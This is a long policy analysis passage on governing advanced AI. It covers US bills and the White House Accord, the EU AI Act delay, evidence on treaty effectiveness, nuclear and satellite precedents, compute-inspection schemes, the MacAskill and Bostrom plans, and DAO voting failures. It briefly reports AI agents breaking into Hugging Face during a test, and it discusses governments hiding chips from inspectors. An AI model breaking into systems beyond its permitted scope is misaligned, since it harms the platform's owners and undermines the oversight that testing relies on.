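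In the legislature, much of the delay comes from vetoes. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models. The fast route needs every senator's consent, and Rand Paul objected that the mandate might reach even medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A separate bipartisan bill was expected to be introduced within a week, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), but talks stalled in under three weeks, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

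The Democrats' victory in November removes some of these obstacles. From January they will have 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 House members. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so a united party would still need four Republicans. It would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House to override a presidential veto. AP found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

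Delay can be useful when it gives legislators time to correct a bill. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. As written, the bill might not cover the event that prompted it. The committee can fix this gap more easily now than after the bill becomes law.

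A president can act much faster by signing an order, because it needs only one person's agreement, but an order is just as easy to undo. According to CGTN (2026), Joe Biden's 2023 order made AI companies share safety test results with the government, and Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office.

### Starting democracy from scratch

Some of these delays date from when people travelled by horse. Under the original US Constitution, members of Congress elected in November normally first met 13 months later. Americans cut the wait to two months in 1933, long after railways had made it unnecessary.

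In *Reimagining Democracy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier asks how people would govern themselves if they landed on another planet with no inherited institutions. He doubts that they would copy today's institutions, since representative democracy was the best that eighteenth-century technology could support. The settlers might represent people by age instead of district, choose legislators by lot, or let everyone lend their vote to anyone and take it back at any time. An AI device might vote on its owner's behalf thousands of times a day, based on preferences it had inferred.

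Schneier held annual workshops on such questions for three years, with about 50 experts each time. They reached no final answers, but he hadn't expected any, so this is poor evidence that design is impossible. His better point is that a country that only adjusts term limits and district boundaries could miss a much better system, just as a climber who only ever steps uphill will stop on the first hilltop, even if there is a mountain across the valley.

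Replacing existing institutions with radically different ones may make government worse. The thought experiment weakens the case for trusting a state merely because it is old, but it isn't evidence that any of the alternatives work. Several countries already use panels chosen by lot for particular policies, which lets people test one of these ideas without giving a panel control of the army. Schneier also wants a system that resists what he calls hacks, such as tax loopholes, which he expects AI to make easier to find.

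### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Each company promised controls to monitor its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them all, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

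*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the one-page text to a constitution and called it "morally binding". The text has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose the firm that will judge it, and the companies will meet to write the standards together. Outsiders also have trouble checking the government's part, because officials review frontier models under a confidential framework. In September, advocates asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

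The Accord had no deadlines until the White House announced some on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by that later date, according to wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

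This is an improvement, and it took about two months, far less than a statute would have. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by signing the contract on New Year's Eve, then release its next three models before it received a report.

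The next steps depend partly on the new Congress. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its promises into law, and legislators could add penalties and choose the auditors, or decide that no further action is needed. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were already "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

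### Correction or retreat?

The European Union took the opposite approach, passing a long statute with penalties and deadlines. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days before that date postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

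Lawmakers had a good reason to wait, because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply weren't ready, and companies couldn't reliably comply without them. The amendment kept the duties and set new dates for them. It also tightened the rules by banning apps that make fake nude images of people. The postponed duties mostly concern particular uses of AI. The Act's separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

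There is also reason to be suspicious of the delay, because large companies had lobbied for it and save money every month it lasts. No high-risk system had operated under the duties, so nobody had practical evidence that they were too strict. The best test will come in December 2027. The postponement will look like a sensible correction if the standards are ready and the duties begin, but a second delay with the standards finished would look like a retreat.

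Colorado's case looks worse than Europe's. Its legislature passed an AI Act in 2024, delayed its start, and then replaced it in May 2026 while xAI and the US Justice Department were suing to block it. The new law relies on giving people notice, and the privacy group EPIC said that it removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Unlike Europe's duties, these requirements have no set date to return. Legislators may have concluded in good faith that the requirements were unworkable, but they replaced the act before any court had ruled on it or any company had to comply with it.

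Legislators who revise a bill under pressure aren't necessarily retreating, since voters are supposed to be able to press them. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding certain duties for developers. After the November election, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Anybody could take part in that election, whereas most citizens lack the influence of a company that threatens to move its data centre.

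Legislators could make the two easier to tell apart by stating in the original law what would justify a delay. The Commission's first proposal for the European postponement did something similar by tying the start of the duties to the readiness of the standards, with a final date that would apply even if the standards weren't ready. An AGI statute could let an agency postpone a duty once, for six months, if the agency published evidence that companies could not comply. After that, the duty would begin unless the legislature voted publicly to stop it.

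## Judging treaty bodies and international projects

A statute binds only the companies that one country's courts can reach. If Congress let an agency halt a dangerous model, a laboratory in another country could go on training its own. Governments usually deal with such problems by treaty. They have signed more than 250,000 treaties, enough for researchers to study how often treaties work.

### How treaties usually perform

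In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They averaged the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis, using 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects that governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report the worst results for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Studies linked that convention to more child labour, whereas one of the largest reductions in child labour followed a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that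 repressive governments sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic favour, knowing that they will face little penalty for a breach.

The study also compared four features that drafters can choose. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no difference outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI governance, because the White House Accord and most similar promises rely on oversight and disclosure.

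Large negotiating forums also tended to produce weaker treaties, perhaps because each extra government asks for another concession. Treaties' effects were largest when governments signed, much smaller at ratification and absent once a treaty came into force, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Hoffman thinks treaties mostly work by changing what officials expect of one another during the talks. Alternatively, governments may sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case the effect is wrongly attributed to the treaty.

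### How far to trust the average

The 53 treaties are about one in every 5,000 treaties, and they are not a random sample. Researchers need good data and some countries outside a treaty for comparison, so it is hard to evaluate a treaty that nearly every country joined. It is even harder to evaluate one that prevented a rare disaster, which would be the purpose of an AGI treaty. An average effect also doesn't show what share of treaties work, so it can't replace the illustrative 10% starting figure used earlier for designs in general.

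The comparison between fields may also favour trade. To put trade flows and torture on one scale, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic reflects how clearly an effect stands out from chance as well as how big it is. With four times as much data, the same effect gets a Z-statistic about twice as large, and trade economists often have figures for thousands of pairs of countries.

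Judging a treaty also requires deciding what it was meant to do. A convention against torture might aim to reduce torture within five years, or to give lawyers a text they can cite in court for the next fifty. A study that tests only for the first aim would miss success at the second. The researchers published their plan beforehand. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* lists the comparisons by field and by enforcement, so they probably didn't go looking for a striking pattern after seeing the results.

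Some scholars find that human rights improve after countries ratify treaties, under the right conditions. But Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that ratifications and human rights scores both follow long trends, and that researchers who ignore this can mistake the two trends for cause and effect. Accounting for these trends might therefore make treaties appear less effective.

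Drafters would most like to use the finding about enforcement, but it is uncertain. Governments accept penalties most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with penalties might have outperformed others even without them. Trade agreements offer another test, because some contain enforceable clauses on labour, the environment and civil rights. Manchin and Santi (2022) studied these clauses across more than 180 countries and found no consistent improvement. According to World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements*, the only significant effect of the enforceable clauses on labour and civil rights was to worsen workers' representation.

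A penalty written into a treaty may not be enough if nobody expects to face it. The United States took Guatemala to arbitration over labour rights and lost in 2017 because it couldn't show that the violations had affected trade, as the treaty required. Breaking financial rules often brings a penalty that no official has to impose. The Wilson Quarterly describes research by the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found that countries kept to International Monetary Fund rules partly to establish their credibility in world markets. A government that broke its word could expect to pay more to borrow.

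### Four attempts at common control

Averages across such different treaties can't show how a body for AGI would work. The four cases below all dealt with a powerful technology or a global danger.

| | Voting | Inspection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (1946, never adopted) | No veto over punishments | An authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear work | Swift punishment, for great powers too |
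| International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | A board of 35 countries, mostly by majority | Visits, cameras, samples and satellite images | A report to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Two-thirds, including majorities of both richer and poorer countries, can tighten existing limits | National reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | Limits on trade with non-members and loss of treaty benefits |
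| Intelsat (1964) | Votes in proportion to use, with 60.1% for the US at first | Hardly any needed | Suspension of members that didn't pay |

The Baruch Plan was the strictest. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed a UN authority to control nuclear work everywhere, starting with uranium mining. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

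The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) got its strongest role from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants and finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations.

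The record of nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War because much of the work was at undeclared sites, and its inspectors visited Iran's main secret sites only after an Iranian opposition group had publicised them. Inspectors did detect North Korea's violations, but sanctions failed to stop the country from leaving the treaty and then testing a bomb in 2006. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be by the 1970s. American promises to defend allies are probably part of the reason.

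The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments signed it two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, even though the treaty affected American industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance*. They first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing them by 1996.

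Researchers disagree about how much of this the treaty caused. The Wilson Quarterly mentions a study which concluded that the treaty merely formalized cuts countries were already making. That may be true of the early cuts, but the treaty also helped to expose later cheating. After 2012, the amount of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, in the atmosphere began to fall more slowly than it should have. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* traces part of the difference to eastern China, where factories had probably started making the gas again. Scientists found this from air samples, without having to enter a factory.

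Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, had much less need to catch cheats, because its members got satellite service and a return on the money they put in. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But important decisions needed 12.5% on top of the American vote, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a disagreement about budgets, contracts or launches lasted 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which Canada, Japan and Australia could supply together. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

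Intelsat's system covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, the United States accepted a limit of 40% of the votes. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later weakened Intelsat's near-monopoly, and its members privatised it in 2001. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will share control of a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence that it will share control of a dangerous one, because telephone satellites could not have been used to overthrow a government.

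### Could anyone see a violation?

A race to build AGI has already begun, as the nuclear race had by 1946, and the leading country would have to persuade its rivals to accept inspectors. AGI also resembles satellites, because companies expect large profits from it and a few countries supply the essential equipment. The Montreal Protocol had the advantage that manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and go on selling refrigerators, but a company that gives up the most capable model has no harmless substitute that earns as much.

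The biggest difference between arms control and AI control is in detecting violations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. In its example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by their warheads. Two data centres can also look the same from outside when one is used to answer customers' questions and the other to train a forbidden model. They differ in what their chips are calculating, and researchers can't yet interpret a finished model well enough to prove to everyone's satisfaction that it is safe.

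A treaty could instead restrict the computing power used for training, since the largest runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests fitting chips with remote monitors and sending inspectors to check a random sample for tampering. If a government had tampered with one chip in a hundred, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This is encouraging, because 300 would be enough for this even in a country with a million chips. But the calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about. Iraq hid its weapons work at unlisted sites, and a government could likewise hide unregistered chips in a warehouse.

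*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on deceiving inspectors. It therefore suggests making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take at least 25 years. A limit on computing power also weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less of it. If they cut the computing power needed for a given model to a tenth, a project that had been well over the limit could fall below it without anyone breaking a rule.

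Some experts are less pessimistic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a study by Mauricio Baker, which argues that enough preparation would reduce the problems to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled before. Governments would also have to use the powers they had. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a surprise inspection of a suspect site, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has taken place. An AGI treaty with the same clause could look strict for decades without anyone finding out whether the treaty worked.

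### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought published an unusually concrete plan by the philosopher Will MacAskill for several governments to build AGI together. Members would agree not to train the largest models outside the project without its permission. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁷ calculations, a figure the project could change.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share secret intelligence, and the other four are part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, isn't on the list because MacAskill hopes that China will join later. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Countries that stayed outside but kept to the training limit would get access to its models, a share of the profits and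 a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit, which is the kind of penalty that Hoffman and colleagues found in more successful treaties.

Voting power would depend on ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Kenya's share of that 10% would be roughly 0.06% of the project. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals, but only countries would vote.

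If the United States wanted to release a powerful new model and every other government objected, it would need two-thirds of the votes, because releasing a model counts as a major decision. The United States has a simple majority on its own, which is enough for ordinary decisions. Whether it could release the model over their objections depends on who holds the other shares.

| Who holds the other shares | Total votes | US share |
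|---|---|---|
| Governments hold them all, with votes | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies buy the 23% that is for sale | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies buy the 23%, and the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% |

If companies buy everything that is for sale, the total vote shrinks and the United States alone passes the two-thirds mark. It could then also amend the treaty, because an amendment is another major decision. Other governments could prevent this by buying slightly more than 1% of the project. They would need more than 11% if the shares of countries in good standing carried no votes, which the draft leaves unclear. Nobody could outvote the United States, because the others have at most 48%.

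MacAskill's summary of the plan would solve the problem with a second test, which requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree to any major decision, so any four could block the release. But the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this test and two physical safeguards described in the summary: switches that would let each founder's leaders shut down the data centres, and a way of splitting the encrypted model so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock it. These omissions are probably slips in an early draft, and MacAskill expects many details to be wrong. A check on paper can find faults of this kind in an afternoon.

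A more serious objection is that the plan depends on American restraint just when the United States would need its partners least. Like Intelsat, MacAskill's project would start with a temporary agreement, which members would replace within five years of building AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The Americans gave up their majority at Intelsat partly because they wanted other countries' goodwill in the Cold War and their satellites were useless without ground stations abroad. A government with AGI might need neither. The shutdown switches are meant to deal with this, but MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse them.

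A country outside the founding group that distrusts the United States would have a different complaint, that the plan gives Washington most of the votes on the most powerful technology in the world. MacAskill acknowledges that the membership is unjust to most of humanity but defends it as possibly the best that Washington would accept. He has become more hesitant about the project since he first wrote the plan, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

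### Using company law instead of a new body

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) thinks a new organisation would take too long to create and would have no track record when it mattered most. He would leave AGI to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. The host government would regulate safety and promise not to seize the companies. Investors would rely on property and company law, which courts have applied for centuries.

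Shared ownership is supposed to reduce rivalry between countries. A Chinese fund with a large stake in an American company would gain from its success, so the Chinese government would have slightly less reason to race against or sabotage it. Wealthy American shareholders would have a reason to oppose nationalisation. Bostrom also considers placing data centres in several countries and running them only while enough governments keep sending a coded signal. A large group of foreign governments could then stop the company if the US government tried to take it over, but no single one could.

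Bostrom argues that his model, in which the developer is a listed company, would be fairer than a purely American state project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, he gives the state project a score of about 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would share control equally and the rest would have none. He estimates worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a state project would be more inclusive. But both scores indicate extreme inequality, and owning shares doesn't always bring control. Anthropic is now a listed company, as the model recommends, and its seven founders can still outvote all the other shareholders in general votes.

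History gives mixed support to the idea that property law would protect shareholders. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the American steel industry, and the Supreme Court made him give it back. But in the 1970s, as oil became much more valuable, Libya, Iraq, Kuwait and Venezuela nationalised foreign oil companies. AGI could be worth far more than oil. A government can also deprive foreign shareholders of much of what they hoped for without taking their shares. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models in mid-2026, a shareholder in Munich would still have owned part of the profits but couldn't have used either model.

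Bostrom's model changes less than MacAskill's, so it needs less new evidence but would also fix fewer problems. Bostrom leaves safety rules mainly to the host government. He concedes that regulators may be too slow, so he suggests close contact between officials and the company. If the government wanted the company to hurry, foreign shareholders would have little power to slow it down and might not want to. Critics also dislike the fortunes that early investors would make from a technology that endangers everyone. Governments could tax those gains, but a tax wouldn't undo a dangerous release.

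The two plans can be partly combined. Bostrom's companies could operate under a treaty that limited training everywhere, which he says would be compatible with his model. The treaty would need inspectors and penalties, which brings back the problem of hidden chips.

### The diplomacy of late 2026

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either plan requires. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

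The Paris Call has barely reached the bottom of the ladder of evidence. Reviewers can check a text for contradictions only if it commits somebody to something, and the Call's commitment to outside testing is weak because a company that skips it can always say that testing wasn't appropriate. The alerts are more promising. If signatories published the alerts they send one another, anyone could compare the reported incidents with those journalists uncovered, which would provide modest evidence from the field within a year.

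Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a laboratory test of promises that rely on embarrassment. Players in a game pledged chips towards a shared target and lost most of their winnings if the group missed it. When they reviewed one another's pledges, as governments do under the Paris climate agreement, they set higher targets but hardly contributed more. Signatories of the Paris Call may likewise make better promises every year without changing what they do.

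Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The framework has no text yet, so it cannot be placed on the ladder. The deadline looks optimistic. Governments planned to finish a UN treaty on plastics by the end of 2024, but the talks collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. Even if diplomats meet the AI deadline, the framework will arrive in November 2027, by which time the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers.

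After the plastics talks collapsed, Rakhyun Kim and Peter Bridgewater proposed a global scientific body that would issue binding recommendations to environmental treaties. A letter in reply, quoted in Briefly's *International environmental treaties cannot be reformed through rational design*, called the idea wrong-headed. The critics may be right about a new body placed above hundreds of existing treaties. But the drafters of the Montreal Protocol designed a rule that let members tighten its limits by vote, and members used it within three years.

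Britain's plan may have better prospects because the negotiating group is smaller and includes both the United States and China. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three resemble the oversight and transparency that made no measurable difference in other treaties.

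British negotiators could improve on that without waiting for a world authority. They might ask G20 members to stop selling advanced chips to any country that refused an inspection, and to agree beforehand how many votes would trigger the ban. A pilot could start with a few data centres in each country, where inspectors would try to find chips that a team from another country had secretly altered. If the inspectors kept missing the altered chips, governments would learn that the inspections were unreliable before they depended on the treaty for their security.

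## Judging organisations run by token votes (DAOs)

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its rules and treasury in software that is meant to carry out automatically whatever its token holders pass. A vote in a treaty body, by contrast, has no effect until governments act on it. The DAO's software runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

### From proposal to payment

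Uniswap, a DAO that governs a cryptocurrency exchange, has issued 1 billion tokens, each good for one vote. Suppose a member wants the DAO's treasury to pay a team of programmers.

1. The member explains the idea on a forum and usually holds trial votes, which cost nothing and bind nobody.
2. Somebody with at least 2.5 million votes submits the proposal as code that will make the payment.
3. The software notes how many votes each account has. A token counts only if its holder has registered it, either to vote directly or to let a delegate vote instead.
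4. Voting runs for about a week. To pass, the proposal needs more votes for than against, and at least 40 million in favour. That minimum, 4% of all tokens, is the quorum.
5. After two more days, in which unhappy members can sell their tokens, anybody can trigger the code, and the software pays the programmers.

*Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) describes two rounds of trial votes. Members proposed simplifying these rounds in late 2022, and a proposer can skip them because they are only customary.

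DAOs are an unusually clear test of whether people can design an institution, because the drafters write the rules before the first vote, the software follows them exactly, and anyone can look up how each account voted. A DAO's drafters can't blame a failure on people ignoring the rules, as the drafters of a company's charter can when its board fails.

Not every DAO goes this far. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries on the Ethereum blockchain. Half voted on the blockchain itself, and the other half voted on a separate website, where voting is free. Most of the DAOs that used a website relied on a few trusted people to carry out the result, and those people could decline to do so.

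### Three disputes over money

The first famous DAO, called The DAO, raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, in spring 2016 to invest in projects that members would choose by vote. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words. Members could leave and withdraw their share, but the software paid them before it reduced their balance. On 17 June somebody used this flaw to withdraw the same share repeatedly, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million.

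An open letter from someone who claimed to be the attacker argued that this wasn't theft because the code had allowed every withdrawal, which was hard to dispute under The DAO's own terms. But a built-in waiting period kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, and Ethereum's developers used that time to write software that would return it. They held an informal poll, in which holders of only about 5% of ether took part and most were in favour. On 20 July most of the network switched to the rewritten ledger. A minority refused, and their version survives as Ethereum Classic. An informal community had overruled the code without any written rule on who could do so.

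Beanstalk, a DAO behind a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, had an emergency rule that let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect as soon as one day after it was submitted. Anyone who deposited money got votes at once. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the treasury, waited a day and took out a flash loan, which needs no security because the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The attacker deposited about $1 billion of borrowed money and so held a two-thirds majority for a few seconds. The proposal passed, the software paid out, and the attacker repaid the loan and kept more than $75 million. Beanstalk lost about $182 million in total.

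This time nobody rewrote the ledger, so the code's result stood. Beanstalk's developers raised new money, restarted the project that August, and put a small group of keyholders in charge of carrying out changes.

The third dispute concerned Compound, a lending service. In July 2024 a trader known as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound's DAO to invest 499,000 of its COMP tokens in their fund for a year, according to Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024). The tokens were worth about $24 million. Members had already voted down two similar proposals, and many probably saw no need to vote against a third. Then 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, as The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) reported.

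Pahari and colleagues traced the winning votes to 29 accounts that had gathered tokens over four months, including 118,089 borrowed from Compound itself. The votes in favour came to less than 7% of all COMP tokens. The group had only bought votes that were for sale to anyone and cast them before the deadline, though opponents called the vote an attack.

Although the software had produced a clear result, the two sides negotiated a different one two days later, before it had paid out. The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) reports that Humpy's side gave up the $24 million, and Compound's representatives offered to put a new scheme to a vote. Under that scheme, members who locked up their tokens would share 30% of each year's new reserves.

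### How few holders decide

Two accounts together held enough tokens to reach Uniswap's quorum of 40 million in June 2026, according to balances analysed by Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*. They were the third and fourth largest holders. The largest, with more than 40 million tokens, was the DAO's own treasury, which can't vote, and the second largest was an account where people send tokens to destroy them. If the two accounts voted for a proposal and fewer votes were cast against it, it would pass, even if nobody holding the other 96% or so of tokens voted.

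The calculation identifies the holders who could decide a vote. They may not be the ones who actually do, because many holders never register their votes. Liu and colleagues think this makes real control even more concentrated, but that doesn't follow. If the two largest holders haven't registered, other accounts would have to reach the quorum, and it might take more of them.

Measures of concentration also depend heavily on who is counted. Liu and colleagues calculated a standard index, the sum of the squares of everyone's percentage share, and got values from 109 to 2,336 for the same Uniswap tokens. The highest value is above 1,800, the level past which American competition officials treat a market as highly concentrated, but a DAO's founders could truthfully advertise the lowest.

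Cardano, another blockchain, has no quorum for its members' delegates and counts only the votes that holders have assigned to a delegate. In March 2026, these were 15.7% of all tokens. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) calculates that a proposal needing 67% of those votes can pass with about 10.5% of all tokens. The drafters chose this rule because nothing could pass with a quorum of half of all tokens.

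These two aren't unusual. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs it studied. Where members had to register their tokens to vote, an average of 21% of tokens were registered. Turnout is much lower, typically about 5% of the tokens in circulation according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). Power was already concentrated in 2023, when *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* found that three or fewer accounts had a majority of the delegated votes in half the DAOs it studied. But founders and other insiders are less dominant than these figures might suggest. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide alone in only 7.54% of them.

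Whoever writes a proposal also has an advantage. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals from 2020 to 2023. The option the proposer voted for got a share of the vote 58.8 percentage points higher than a similar option the proposer hadn't chosen. About a third of this advantage came from the proposer's own tokens. The rest may come from members following the proposer's lead or from proposers putting forward things they already know to be popular, and the data can't separate the two. In the largest financial DAOs, the gap was about half as big.

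### Repairs that look familiar

DAOs have added safeguards since 2016, and most of them have an older counterpart.

| Repair | What it is meant to stop | Older counterpart | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays before voting and payment | Borrowed votes, instant theft | Cooling-off period | Nobody notices in time |
| Delegates | Decisions by a tiny minority | Elected representatives | A few delegates gather most of the votes |
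| Locking up tokens | Buying votes for a single ballot | Long-term shareholding | Middlemen lock tokens for others and keep the votes |
| A council that can cancel or freeze | Hostile proposals and thefts | Board with emergency powers | The council blocks a legitimate decision |
| Identity checks | One person posing as many | Electoral roll | Hardly anyone registers |

None of the DAOs in the sample that required members to lock their tokens had suffered an attack by somebody buying up votes. But members dislike tying up their money for as long as four years, so they hand their tokens to a middleman, who locks them and gives the members something they can sell in return. One such middleman, Convex, now has 53% of the votes in Curve, a large DAO.

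Identity checks keep out legitimate voters as well as impostors. Goldfinch lets anyone own its tokens but requires an identity check to vote, and members have registered only 0.43% of its tokens. Nexus Mutual checks people's identity before they can own tokens, and its members have registered 72% of them.

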